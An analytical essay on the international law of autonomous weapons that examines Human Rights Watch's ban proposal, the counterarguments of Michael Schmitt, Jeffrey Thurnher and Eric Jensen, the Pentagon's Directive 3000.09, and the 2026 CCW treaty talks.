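# Michael Schmitt, Eric Jensen and the Lieber Institute on the law of autonomous weapons

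## The ban proposal, the authors and the law they apply

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The legal dispute over these weapons took its present shape in November 2012, when the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report urging governments to ban them before they reached the battlefield. Two American scholars of the law of war, Michael Schmitt and Eric Talbot Jensen, oppose a ban in advance. In their view, these weapons can already be governed by the law of armed conflict, the international law that regulates how wars are fought (also called international humanitarian law). Both men now have ties to the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy at West Point.

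### The report of November 2012

Human Rights Watch wrote the 50-page report with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School and released it on 19 November 2012. The report's main legal claim was that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Military necessity, as a rule, limits force to what the defeat of the enemy requires. Human Rights Watch added that the weapons might violate the Martens Clause, a treaty provision dating from 1899 under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect people in cases no specific rule covers.

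Some of the objections did not depend on those rules. In the press release for the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that the machines would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for the harm would weaken the law's power to deter. It proposed a pre-emptive ban, a treaty prohibition that states adopt before anyone has fielded the weapon. There seemed to be time for one, because some military and robotics experts expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years, according to the summary in Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity*.

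The organisation stated its legal claim more firmly in the report's summary than in the body. The body offered "an initial evaluation" that the robots "would appear to be incapable" of compliance, which was a forecast about machines not yet built. The summary said without qualification that they were "unable to meet legal standards". Schmitt set out to rebut this stronger version, which is closer to the claim needed to justify a ban.

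According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began to campaign for the ban in April 2013, and a month later Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria. That November, 117 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the subject in May 2014.

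### What counts as autonomous

Most of this literature takes its definition from Directive 3000.09, an internal policy document of the US Department of Defense. The directive classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The definition expressly includes systems that a human supervises and can override.

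Human Rights Watch instead sorted weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of decisions leading to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person chooses the target and the weapon attacks it. A pilot who launches a "fire-and-forget" missile is in the loop, because the missile locks onto a target the pilot has identified and then flies on without help. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the system picks and attacks targets while a person watches and can step in. The Aegis system on American warships and the Patriot on land can work this way against incoming missiles, and so can Israel's Iron Dome against rockets.

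A weapon with a human out of the loop has no supervisor after launch. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, wrote that no such weapon had yet moved beyond the design stage. That is doubtful on a literal reading of the Pentagon's definition. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes it as arguably autonomous. The article also describes a newer munition, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly find, choose and strike targets without an operator. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that even with such weapons, people must program the system's parameters and decide to use it in a particular place.

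The two vocabularies differ. The Pentagon classes a supervised Patriot battery as an autonomous weapon system, but by Schmitt and Thurnher's account Human Rights Watch did not propose to ban supervised systems of this kind. A statement about "autonomous weapons" can therefore be true under only one of the definitions. Schmitt and Thurnher adopt the Pentagon's definition but mostly argue about "fully autonomous" systems, which have no supervisor.

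A weapon's class also depends on more than its engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts a human in the loop. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before a swarm of drones reaches them, the directive does not make clear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it hunted them one by one.

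### Directive 3000.09, from 2012 to 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It is dated 21 November, two days after Human Rights Watch released its report, though both of Schmitt's 2013 articles give its date as 2 November.

Its central requirement was that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To support this, operators had to have controls that were easy to understand, showed the system's status and came with clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The military departments had to certify that operators had trained on the system and knew its limits, including how it might behave when an adversary interfered with it. Designers also had to include safeguards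 against tampering and loss of control.

The directive required anyone in the department who wanted to develop an autonomous weapon to take the proposal through a review by senior officials or show that it met an exemption. It did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It is hard to tell how much the review requirement has mattered in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told the trade outlet Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no program had met the conditions for review, or any that did had received a waiver, which the deputy secretary may grant "in cases of urgent military need".

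The key phrase also has no agreed definition. In a 2016 statement reported by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. The standard does not require an operator to have constant control.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original 2012 directive on 25 January 2023. The document grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that it added ethical principles that new weapons programs must follow, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through, and a working group to oversee the process, but found no major new limits on development. The directive keeps the standard of appropriate human judgment and the senior review, which can still be waived. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these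 weapons must still take proper care and obey the law of war, along with any treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement that apply, according to Garamone's summary for the department, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the risks and judged that it did not radically change the 2012 policy, which is largely consistent with the department's own account.

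The 2023 text may not last much longer. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary of defense, worried that a rapid revision might compress testing or limit how far commanders and operators can exercise judgment over the use of force. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December 2026. Congress was meanwhile considering its own instructions. In the summer, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a detailed Senate draft and a less detailed House one. It was uncertain whether either would pass.

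All of this is national policy, which a government can rewrite. Schmitt and Human Rights Watch disagree about international law, which binds the United States whatever the directive contains.

### The rules behind the argument

International law binds states mainly through treaties, which bind the states that join them, and through custom, which consists of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty, whether or not a treaty contains them. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies most rules on attacks, but Schmitt and Thurnher accept that most of the treaty's rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect custom. When they argue that existing law will control American autonomous weapons, they are referring largely to customary law.

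Besides satisfying distinction and proportionality, an attack must comply with the Protocol's rules on precautions in attack. Article 57 obliges attackers to verify targets, choose less harmful means and otherwise spare civilians where feasible. If a commander wants to strike an ammunition depot next to a block of flats, distinction requires that the depot be a military objective. Proportionality requires a judgment on whether the likely deaths in the flats would be excessive compared with the military gain from destroying the depot. Precautions oblige the commander to check the intelligence, and to use a smaller bomb or strike when the flats are empty if that is feasible.

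Schmitt and Thurnher give military necessity a different role than Human Rights Watch did. They treat it as the state's interest in fighting effectively, which the law as a whole balances against humanity, the interest in limiting harm.

Distinction, proportionality and precautions govern how a force uses a weapon, while other rules determine whether the weapon itself is lawful. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, illustrates the difference with a rifle, which is lawful even though a soldier who shoots a civilian with it uses it unlawfully, and a biological weapon, which is unlawful in itself ("unlawful per se"), even against enemy troops. One of the oldest rules on weapons themselves prohibits those of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering to combatants. The prohibition dates from the Hague rules of 1899, Article 35(2)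 of Additional Protocol I repeats it, and it also binds the United States as customary law. The law also forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, such as those that users cannot direct at a specific military objective.

Schmitt's main complaint about *Losing Humanity* is that it blurs the question of whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with the question of whether a particular use is unlawful. Showing that a robot would break the rules in some settings proves that using it there would be unlawful, but does not by itself justify banning the weapon. He also draws a conclusion that is awkward for both camps. If the systems could not meet the standards Human Rights Watch cited, customary international law would already make them unlawful in themselves, without a new treaty.

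### The authors and their texts

Schmitt was chairman of the International Law Department at the US Naval War College when he wrote this, and held an honorary chair at Durham University. He was also general editor of the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber warfare. In 2003 he had argued with Human Rights Watch over the conduct of the invasion of Iraq. Jeffrey Thurnher, his co-author on *Out of the Loop*, was an Army lieutenant colonel and military professor in the same department. Thurnher had published on fully autonomous targeting in October 2012, a month before the Human Rights Watch report. Both wrote in their own names and noted that their views were not necessarily those of the Department of Defense.

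Jensen came to the subject from the military. According to his Brigham Young University faculty profile, *Eric T. Jensen*, he spent twenty years in the Army, first as a cavalry officer and then as a military lawyer. He served in Bosnia, Macedonia and Baghdad and was chief of the Army's International Law Branch. He taught at Fordham for two years, joined the Brigham Young law faculty in 2011 and was one of the experts who prepared the *Tallinn Manual*. In 2016 and 2017 he was special counsel to the Defense Department's general counsel.

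Schmitt co-directs the Lieber Institute's manual on artificial intelligence in warfare, though his author's notes of 2013 list no post at West Point. Jensen has been a senior fellow of the institute since 2016, according to his Brigham Young University CV, and he spoke at its annual workshops in 2022 and 2024. He holds the fellowship alongside his professorship in Utah, and it is no reason to read his articles as the institute's position.

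Most of the main texts predate that fellowship. Schmitt's reply to Human Rights Watch, subtitled "A Reply to the Critics", appeared in the online pages of the *Harvard National Security Journal* in February 2013. *Out of the Loop*, a longer paper partly based on it, followed in the journal itself in May. Jensen published "Future War, Future Law" that summer and "The Future of the Law of Armed Conflict: Ostriches, Butterflies, and Nanobots" in 2014.

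Jensen, by then a fellow, published two more articles in 2020 in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the Naval War College. One deals with autonomy and precautions in attack. "The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict" argues that this law does not require human judgment.

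## The case against a pre-emptive ban

Schmitt and Thurnher write that existing law prohibits a weapon, whatever the target, if it causes needless suffering, if nobody can aim it at a military objective, or if its effects are beyond the user's control. They argue that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful on any of these grounds. They also claim that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, and that in 2013 it was too early for one.

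### When a weapon is unlawful as such

The rule against needless suffering concerns a weapon's effect on the combatant it hits, not how it selected that combatant. If an autonomous aircraft carried a bomb designed to leave fragments that surgeons would struggle to find, the combination would be unlawful because of the bomb, not the aircraft's autonomy.

A weapon with uncontrollable effects is unlawful even if it strikes its target accurately. The standard example is a contagion released among enemy troops. Schmitt and Thurnher add the example of an autonomous program that searches for computer infrastructure shared by soldiers and civilians and attacks it. The program would be unlawful as such if its malware was likely to spread into civilian networks and cause injury or physical damage there.

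Most of the dispute is about targeting. Human Rights Watch had argued that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians, least of all where fighters wear no uniform. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that even if that were true, it would not make the robots themselves unlawful. Iraq's SCUD missile attacks on cities in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were unlawful because the missiles were too inaccurate to reliably hit the military objectives there. But the missile itself was lawful, because Iraq could also have used it against troops in open desert, and some did strike very large military bases without seriously endangering civilians.

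They apply the same reasoning to an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. A force could lawfully send it against a tank formation in a remote part of the desert, or use it from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes, because no civilians would be there. Using it along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful.

This permission applies only if the force can confine the weapon to the empty area, through its range or its programming. Arguably the force must also limit how long the weapon operates, since few places stay free of civilians for ever. If a state designs an anti-personnel system for cities, where civilians and fighters mix, the system must be able to tell them apart. Without that ability it is unlawful as such, even though a weapon with the same sensors designed for the desert would be lawful.

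This convincingly answers the claim that existing law already forbids the whole class, but one of the article's footnotes complicates it. Schmitt and Thurnher write there that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate weapons today, because accuracy has improved. Those bombs could also have been used against troops in a desert. If they would now be unlawful as such, then one suitable setting is not always enough to make a weapon lawful, and a crude autonomous system could become unlawful as better ones appear.

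The argument also does not show that states should refrain from making a new rule. The SCUD was a lawful missile and Iraq still fired it at cities. Someone who wants a ban may reasonably think that a weapon that is safe only in the desert will be used elsewhere. States acted on that kind of worry in the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The United States joined neither, and Schmitt and Thurnher attribute this partly to debates that had drifted from the law and military reality.

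### Weapons reviews and the Martens Clause

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine, when they study, develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher think customary international law also requires a legal review of new weapons, but that a state outside the Protocol, such as the United States, need only complete it before using the weapon. American policy is stricter and calls for one legal review before formal development of an autonomous weapon, another before fielding, and a review of any significant modification.

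These reviews are narrow. Lawyers assess the weapon's intended use, not every possible misuse. They generally leave out proportionality and precautions, because both depend on the circumstances of a particular attack. Malware written for one specific attack is an exception, since reviewers may be able to foresee the civilian harm. The US Air Force's checklist essentially covers whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective. An autonomous weapon that works well would pass, so Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that reviews will impede the development of such weapons.

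This is awkward for the rest of their case. They say existing law will control these weapons, mainly through the rules on how forces use them, but the only legal check before fielding mostly doesn't cover those rules. The burden then falls on commanders, who have to know what a complicated machine will do in a particular place.

Human Rights Watch wanted reviewers to apply the Martens Clause as well, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had taken the same view in a 2006 guide to weapons reviews. Schmitt and Thurnher read the clause as a fallback for gaps in the law, because it applies only "in cases not covered" by Additional Protocol I or other international agreements. There were many gaps in 1899, but states have since concluded treaties on incendiary weapons, mines and cluster munitions, as well as the Protocol's general rules, and customary law has grown. They think the chance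 that a future weapon would satisfy all of these rules and still violate the clause is "exceptionally low".

Schmitt and Thurnher's reading of the Martens Clause follows the text, but it assumes that a general rule on indiscriminate weapons "covers" whether a machine may select human targets, which ban advocates deny. Schmitt and Thurnher also quote the International Court of Justice, which called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid change in military technology. That description suggests a more active role for the clause than they give it.

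### Choosing the less harmful weapon

The article's most original part concerns a precaution in Article 57, the duty to choose the feasible means likely to cause the least civilian harm without giving up military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher call this duty the key to the controversy because it can count both for and against autonomous weapons.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar at the edge of a town and can send either a crewed aircraft or an autonomous one. The figures below are invented, and in each case the expected harm is low enough to satisfy proportionality.

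| Civilians each strike is expected to harm | Is the crewed strike feasible? | Existing law | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed 4, autonomous 1 | Yes | Requires the autonomous strike, if feasible | The crewed strike remains lawful, with three more civilians harmed |
| Crewed 1, autonomous 4 | Yes | Forbids the autonomous strike | None |
| Crewed 1, autonomous 4 | No: air defences would probably shoot the aircraft down | Permits the autonomous strike | No strike: four fewer civilians harmed, but the radar survives |

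The first two rows set out Schmitt and Thurnher's argument. The law already forbids using an autonomous weapon when a crewed strike would do less harm without lowering the chance of success or putting the crew at significant risk, so a ban would add no protection in that case. If the autonomous weapon would do less harm, a ban would rule it out and leave the more harmful crewed strike lawful.

The third row is the difficult one because the duty to choose the less harmful weapon applies only among feasible options, and Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity". Most of the reasons they give for expecting the United States to want full autonomy involve cases where the alternative is not feasible, such as when an enemy jams the link to a remotely piloted aircraft or the fighting moves too fast for a human operator. In those conditions, an autonomous weapon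 may make possible an attack that would otherwise not have happened, rather than replace a more harmful one. In that case, a ban would spare civilians but impose a military disadvantage.

Schmitt answers this in his earlier reply to Human Rights Watch. He argues that the law protects combatants as well as civilians, and that until 1949 it was concerned almost exclusively with combatants. It does not oblige an attacker to accept risk for its own sake. He therefore thinks it perverse to outlaw a weapon that spares the attacker's troops without increasing the danger to civilians. This argument does not cover the third row, where the danger to civilians does increase.

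How often the first row would occur is an empirical question. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that an autonomous system might carry non-lethal weapons or better sensors than the available crewed systems, or make better decisions in a dangerous and fast-changing environment. Because it has no life to protect, it could also hold its fire until someone shot at it, which would remove much of the doubt about who was a combatant. In the reply, Schmitt admitted that nobody could yet "authoritatively conclude" that the systems would be less harmful, but he defended keeping the option of finding out.

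Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could read a person's intentions, and feared the loss of the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing. Schmitt and Thurnher respond that the law may not demand more of a machine than of a person, and they cite mistakes that people have made. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Schmitt and Thurnher also point to Rwanda and the Balkans, where emotion did not restrain the killers.

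These cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but not that an autonomous weapon would make fewer. The computers on the *Vincennes* had the altitude right, but a machine might still have failed to identify the aircraft as civilian.

A deeper objection is that the choice-of-means rule requires a usable estimate of the harm each weapon will do, and the commander may be unable to make one. Jonathan Herbach, a legal scholar, argued in 2012 that nobody could gauge the civilian risk from autonomous combat robots well enough, and that the duty of precaution therefore forbade fielding them. Schmitt and Thurnher reject his view of both the facts and the law in a footnote, without giving reasons. His argument deserved a fuller answer, since their own depends on such estimates being possible.

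In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher could cite for support a 2011 report in which the Red Cross observed that robots do not act from grief or self-interest and that human soldiers' record of obeying the law is "far from perfect". By May 2021 the Red Cross was recommending new binding rules, because it was concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where. It proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest. Such rules could still allow some of the uses Schmitt and Thurnher want to protect, such as a strike on tanks in the desert, so their argument is much stronger against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against this proposal.

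### Was it too early?

Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board". Israel's Harpy already made that claim doubtful in 2013, and Russia's V2U makes it even harder to defend. The case for waiting is weaker now than in 2013, when one could say that nobody knew what the weapons would look like. It is now fair to ask states that want to keep these weapons for evidence that the weapons spare civilians.

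Another premise was that robots would not "go rogue". Schmitt and Thurnher dismissed the idea of rogue robots as a Hollywood invention, citing an interview with Alan Schultz of the US Naval Research Laboratory, and named enemy tampering as "the one real risk". They accepted that the systems would malfunction, but compared this to a missile losing its guidance. The comparison suits simple weapons better than the ones they predicted, which would learn from their surroundings and make decisions about complex problems. Unlike a missile that has lost its guidance, a system that has learned to misidentify its targets can keep attacking, even without a will of its own, and every copy of it may share the error.

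They also argued that states would not agree to a ban. In their view, the law of armed conflict reflects compromises between military necessity and humanity, and states will not give up a weapon before they know its military value. They found only one contemporary precedent for banning a weapon before anyone had fielded it, the 1995 protocol on permanently blinding lasers. They said states gave up very little by agreeing to it, because lasers that blind temporarily can generally serve the same military purpose.

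The protocol on blinding lasers helps supporters of a ban more than opponents acknowledge. It shows that an advance ban is possible when an acceptable substitute exists. A remotely piloted aircraft can often replace an autonomous system that hunts individual people in a town, but there may be no substitute for one that intercepts a salvo of missiles in seconds. This is a reason to expect narrow prohibitions to succeed where a general one fails.

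### Jensen's case for acting early

At the same time, Jensen was telling lawyers that "the time to act is now." In *Future War, Future Law*, Jensen (2013) argued that existing law would probably suffice for most future conflicts, but that states should identify and fill the gaps before new weapons arrived. He did not mean a ban, and he used the crossbow as a warning against one. By tradition, the Lateran Council of 1139 outlawed the weapon in wars between Christians because it let a peasant kill a knight from a distance. Jensen remarked that the prohibition hardly lasted beyond the vote.

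Jensen (2014), in *The Future of the Law of Armed Conflict*, developed the point by contrasting the ostrich of legend, which buries its head in the sand, with the *Heliconius* butterfly, which evolves together with the passion vine. As the vine developed toxins against the butterfly, the butterfly became able to absorb them and use them against its own predators. Jensen wants the law to adapt to technology as the butterfly adapted to the vine.

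Jensen's practical reason is that law guides weapons developers. A lawyer carrying out an Article 36 review checks existing rules to see what is permissible. If the rules do not clearly fit the weapon, each lawyer or government has to use its own discretion, and the same technology may pass in one country and fail in another. Jensen illustrates the problem with a virus that gives everyone who catches it a mild flu but kills only the president, whose DNA it targets. It is hard to say when the "attack" takes place, or whether infecting the students who pass the virus on counts as an attack on civilians.

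The two positions are easily compatible on bans, but less so on whether existing law is adequate. Jensen's "ostrich" is the lawyer who says that current rules are sufficient and that new technologies must conform to them or not be used. Schmitt and Thurnher come close to saying this when they call the existing restrictions "sufficiently robust" and quote the Red Cross as saying that new technologies must abide by the law rather than change it. They also thought it naive to draw definitive conclusions before the weapons were better understood, whereas Jensen wanted lawyers to start work before the weapons existed.

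Schmitt and Jensen differ less in practice, since both can accept legal change through expert interpretation, without a new treaty. Jensen notes that the experts Schmitt led on the *Tallinn Manual* had to interpret or develop the law in places. For example, most of them thought that the traditional definition of an attack was inadequate for cyber operations, and that disabling a computer system might also qualify.

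Adapting the law early need not mean tightening it. Jensen would extend the idea of an attack to bring malware and viruses under regulation, but on autonomous weapons he leans toward looser limits. He expected them to become the "predominant" actors on the battlefield, a much bolder forecast than that of Schmitt and Thurnher, who called robot wars "pure science fiction". If the current understanding of discrimination in attack is hard to reconcile with machines making the decision, he suggested, it may have to evolve. A ban advocate could accept everything Jensen says about timing and still want stricter law.

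### The treaty talks

States have shown far more interest in new rules than Schmitt and Thurnher expected. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up further consultations on autonomous weapons but did not ban them. The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, held in Geneva in November 2026, was a harder test because all 128 parties must agree.

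More than 100 states had been pressing for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the main proposal was for a binding protocol by 2028, and that a clear majority backed it early in the week.

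Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. An expert group had already adopted a heavily diluted report in September. By Thursday of the conference week, delegates were discussing a sentence under which the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Schmitt and Thurnher could have accepted much of that. At about two on Saturday morning, a draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

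Ziegler (2026) likewise reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028 and that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Løvold gives the United States more of the responsibility, saying that both countries wore the text down and got what they wanted.

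Schmitt and Thurnher called an international consensus on prohibition "highly implausible", and so far they have been right. But they were wrong to suggest that the idea would gain little support. A majority wanted binding rules, and the final drafts still mentioned prohibitions until Russia had those references removed. The lack of consensus is largely due to a procedure that gives each party a veto. Løvold concludes that states that want rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. They could make a treaty among themselves, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless those countries joined.

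## Whether the law requires a human to judge each attack

Without a new treaty, whether the use of autonomous weapons is lawful depends on what the existing rules require of the people who use them. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions all involve value judgments, and a machine that picks its own targets seems to remove the person who would make them. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that people still make these judgments, only earlier. Jensen, writing seven years later, argues that the law does not require a person to make them.

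### Judging before the launch

In a proportionality assessment, software can estimate the civilian harm much more easily than the military advantage. American forces already estimate civilian casualties with a procedure called the collateral damage estimate methodology, which takes into account the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that people are inside them. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that an autonomous weapon could run a similar calculation. In the American procedure, the estimate determines how senior an officer must approve the strike, but not whether the strike is lawful. That officer still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage.

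Military advantage is harder to program because it depends on circumstances. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so five expected civilian deaths might be acceptable at first and excessive later. Schmitt and Thurnher thought machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of this kind soon. They suggested that a person make the assessment in advance by setting a numerical limit on the civilian harm the system may cause when it attacks a given type of target. During the mission, the system would estimate the harm from each possible strike. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the system would break off the attack or ask a human operator for guidance.

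In intense fighting, they write, a limit of one civilian death per tank destroyed would generally be reasonable. The commander should not launch a system with that limit if nobody can adjust it and the fighting is at a stage where destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths. If the limit is adjustable, operators could change it before launch or remotely during the mission. More advanced software might adjust the limit itself, within rules set by people. It could allow more harm per tank when tanks were massed together, because each then poses a greater threat, or when a tank was heading towards the front.

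A limit on expected civilian deaths per target doesn't limit the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is one, and that a system finds twenty tanks in an afternoon, one after another. It estimates that each strike will kill 0.9 civilians on average. Every strike is within the limit, but the expected total is eighteen deaths, and nobody has judged whether destroying twenty tanks justifies that. Designers could add a limit for the whole mission, but someone would then have to decide how many civilian deaths the mission could justify before knowing what the system would find.

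A human would also set the level of doubt about a target's identity at which the system must hold its fire. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian. Schmitt and Thurnher read this as forbidding an attack only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, since some doubt is almost always present. The software would estimate how likely a person is to be a combatant. A small body suggests a child, for example, while someone launching a missile is probably a fighter. The level of doubt that stops an attack could be higher on an active battlefield than in a calm area, and operators might lower it after reports that displaced civilians had arrived.

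Schmitt and Thurnher admit that these examples are too simple and that the programming would be very difficult. There is also a legal difficulty, because no treaty expresses reasonable doubt as a percentage, so an army that programs a threshold has to choose one. An advantage is that investigators can examine the programmed figure afterwards, which they cannot do with a soldier's hunch.

Timing is the scheme's acknowledged weak point. When people control a weapon, they can sometimes reconsider the attack until impact, but with most autonomous weapons the human judgments are fixed at launch, or when operators can no longer adjust the settings. Planners might base those settings on a study of when civilians use a road, but the civilians may since have changed their habits. The longer the system runs after the last human input, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate,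 and the less reasonable the decision to launch becomes. The Pentagon's 2012 directive addressed this by requiring that weapons be designed to complete an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else stop or seek further human input.

I think this is the most useful part of their account, because a superior or a court can examine how old the last human judgment was and how much could have changed since. But it also counts against one of the main uses they have in mind, because nobody can update the limits when communications are jammed.

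### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Human Rights Watch had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon did. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that people program the system and decide to launch it. Someone who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a system that cannot recognise civilians into an area where civilians and fighters mix. Commanders are liable if they order such an attack, or if they know of it and neither stop it nor act against those responsible. Schmitt and Thurnher dismiss as "spurious" the idea that designers might be liable too, unless the designers built the system specifically to commit a war crime.

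Somebody is at fault in all these cases. Suppose instead that a system has passed its tests, a commander launches it in a suitable area, and it destroys a line of farm vehicles because of an error that nobody foresaw. The launch was reasonable by Schmitt and Thurnher's standard, so there is no crime. Their statement that humans "will always be accountable" then means only that someone must justify the launch, and the deaths may go unpunished.

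In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, accepts that this gap exists but denies that it is unique to machines. He points out that a soldier who attacks an ambulance, honestly believing it to be a tank, commits no war crime either, even if the belief was grossly negligent. He thinks the important question is whether autonomous weapons would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

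Heller would also hold more people liable than Schmitt and Thurnher would. In one of his examples, a weapon misidentifies police uniforms as military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer knew about the flaw, but the officer who activated the weapon did not. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Schmitt and Thurnher's rule would apparently excuse that programmer, which is hard to defend. But they are too confident that any recklessness will be punished. Heller notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, except for command responsibility, and that customary law accepts recklessness only sometimes.

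In 2003 an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado jet. The missile's computer routines made the error possible, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during development. The victims were allied airmen, not civilians, but a similar error with causes spread this widely could kill civilians without any one person having the knowledge that a conviction requires.

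Administrative inquiries suit such failures better because they can lead to sanctions and reforms without proof of criminal intent. The legal scholar Laura Dickinson has proposed them for autonomous weapons, and Jensen endorses the idea. But the armed forces would often be investigating themselves.

### Jensen's argument from disagreement

In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, Jensen (2020) examines what states have said about human control, mainly in the Geneva talks. He finds no consensus and concludes that the law does not currently require a human decision to select and attack a target, though states could agree on such a rule later. He proposes a standard of the "best application possible" of the law, rather than the best "humanly possible". Under this standard, an officer's involvement would have no legal value of its own if a machine applied the rules better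 than any officer could.

*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) shows a wide range of views. Greece and Germany hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets. Britain wants people to exercise control throughout a weapon's development and use, but says that direct human involvement in every action may be neither practical nor desirable. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, said in May 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". He held that the treaties aim at distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that human control can help to achieve these but is not an end in itself.

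The Red Cross disagrees. It said in 2019 that the rules require those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make context-specific judgments, and that AI systems must be designed and used so that combatants can make them. *Rethinking Meaningful Human Control* (2020) likewise describes human control over the effects of weapons as deeply embedded in the law.

Jensen tests his position against each clause of Article 57. The first requires "constant care" for civilians in all military operations. He applies it even to autonomous supply vehicles, which he says must be able to avoid harming people. The next clause addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Red Cross reads this phrase as requiring human judgment, but Jensen doesn't think the text is that clear. He reads it as spreading responsibility across the chain of command, and cites the conference that drafted the Protocol,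 where Switzerland complained that the wording might burden junior soldiers with decisions that belonged to their superiors.

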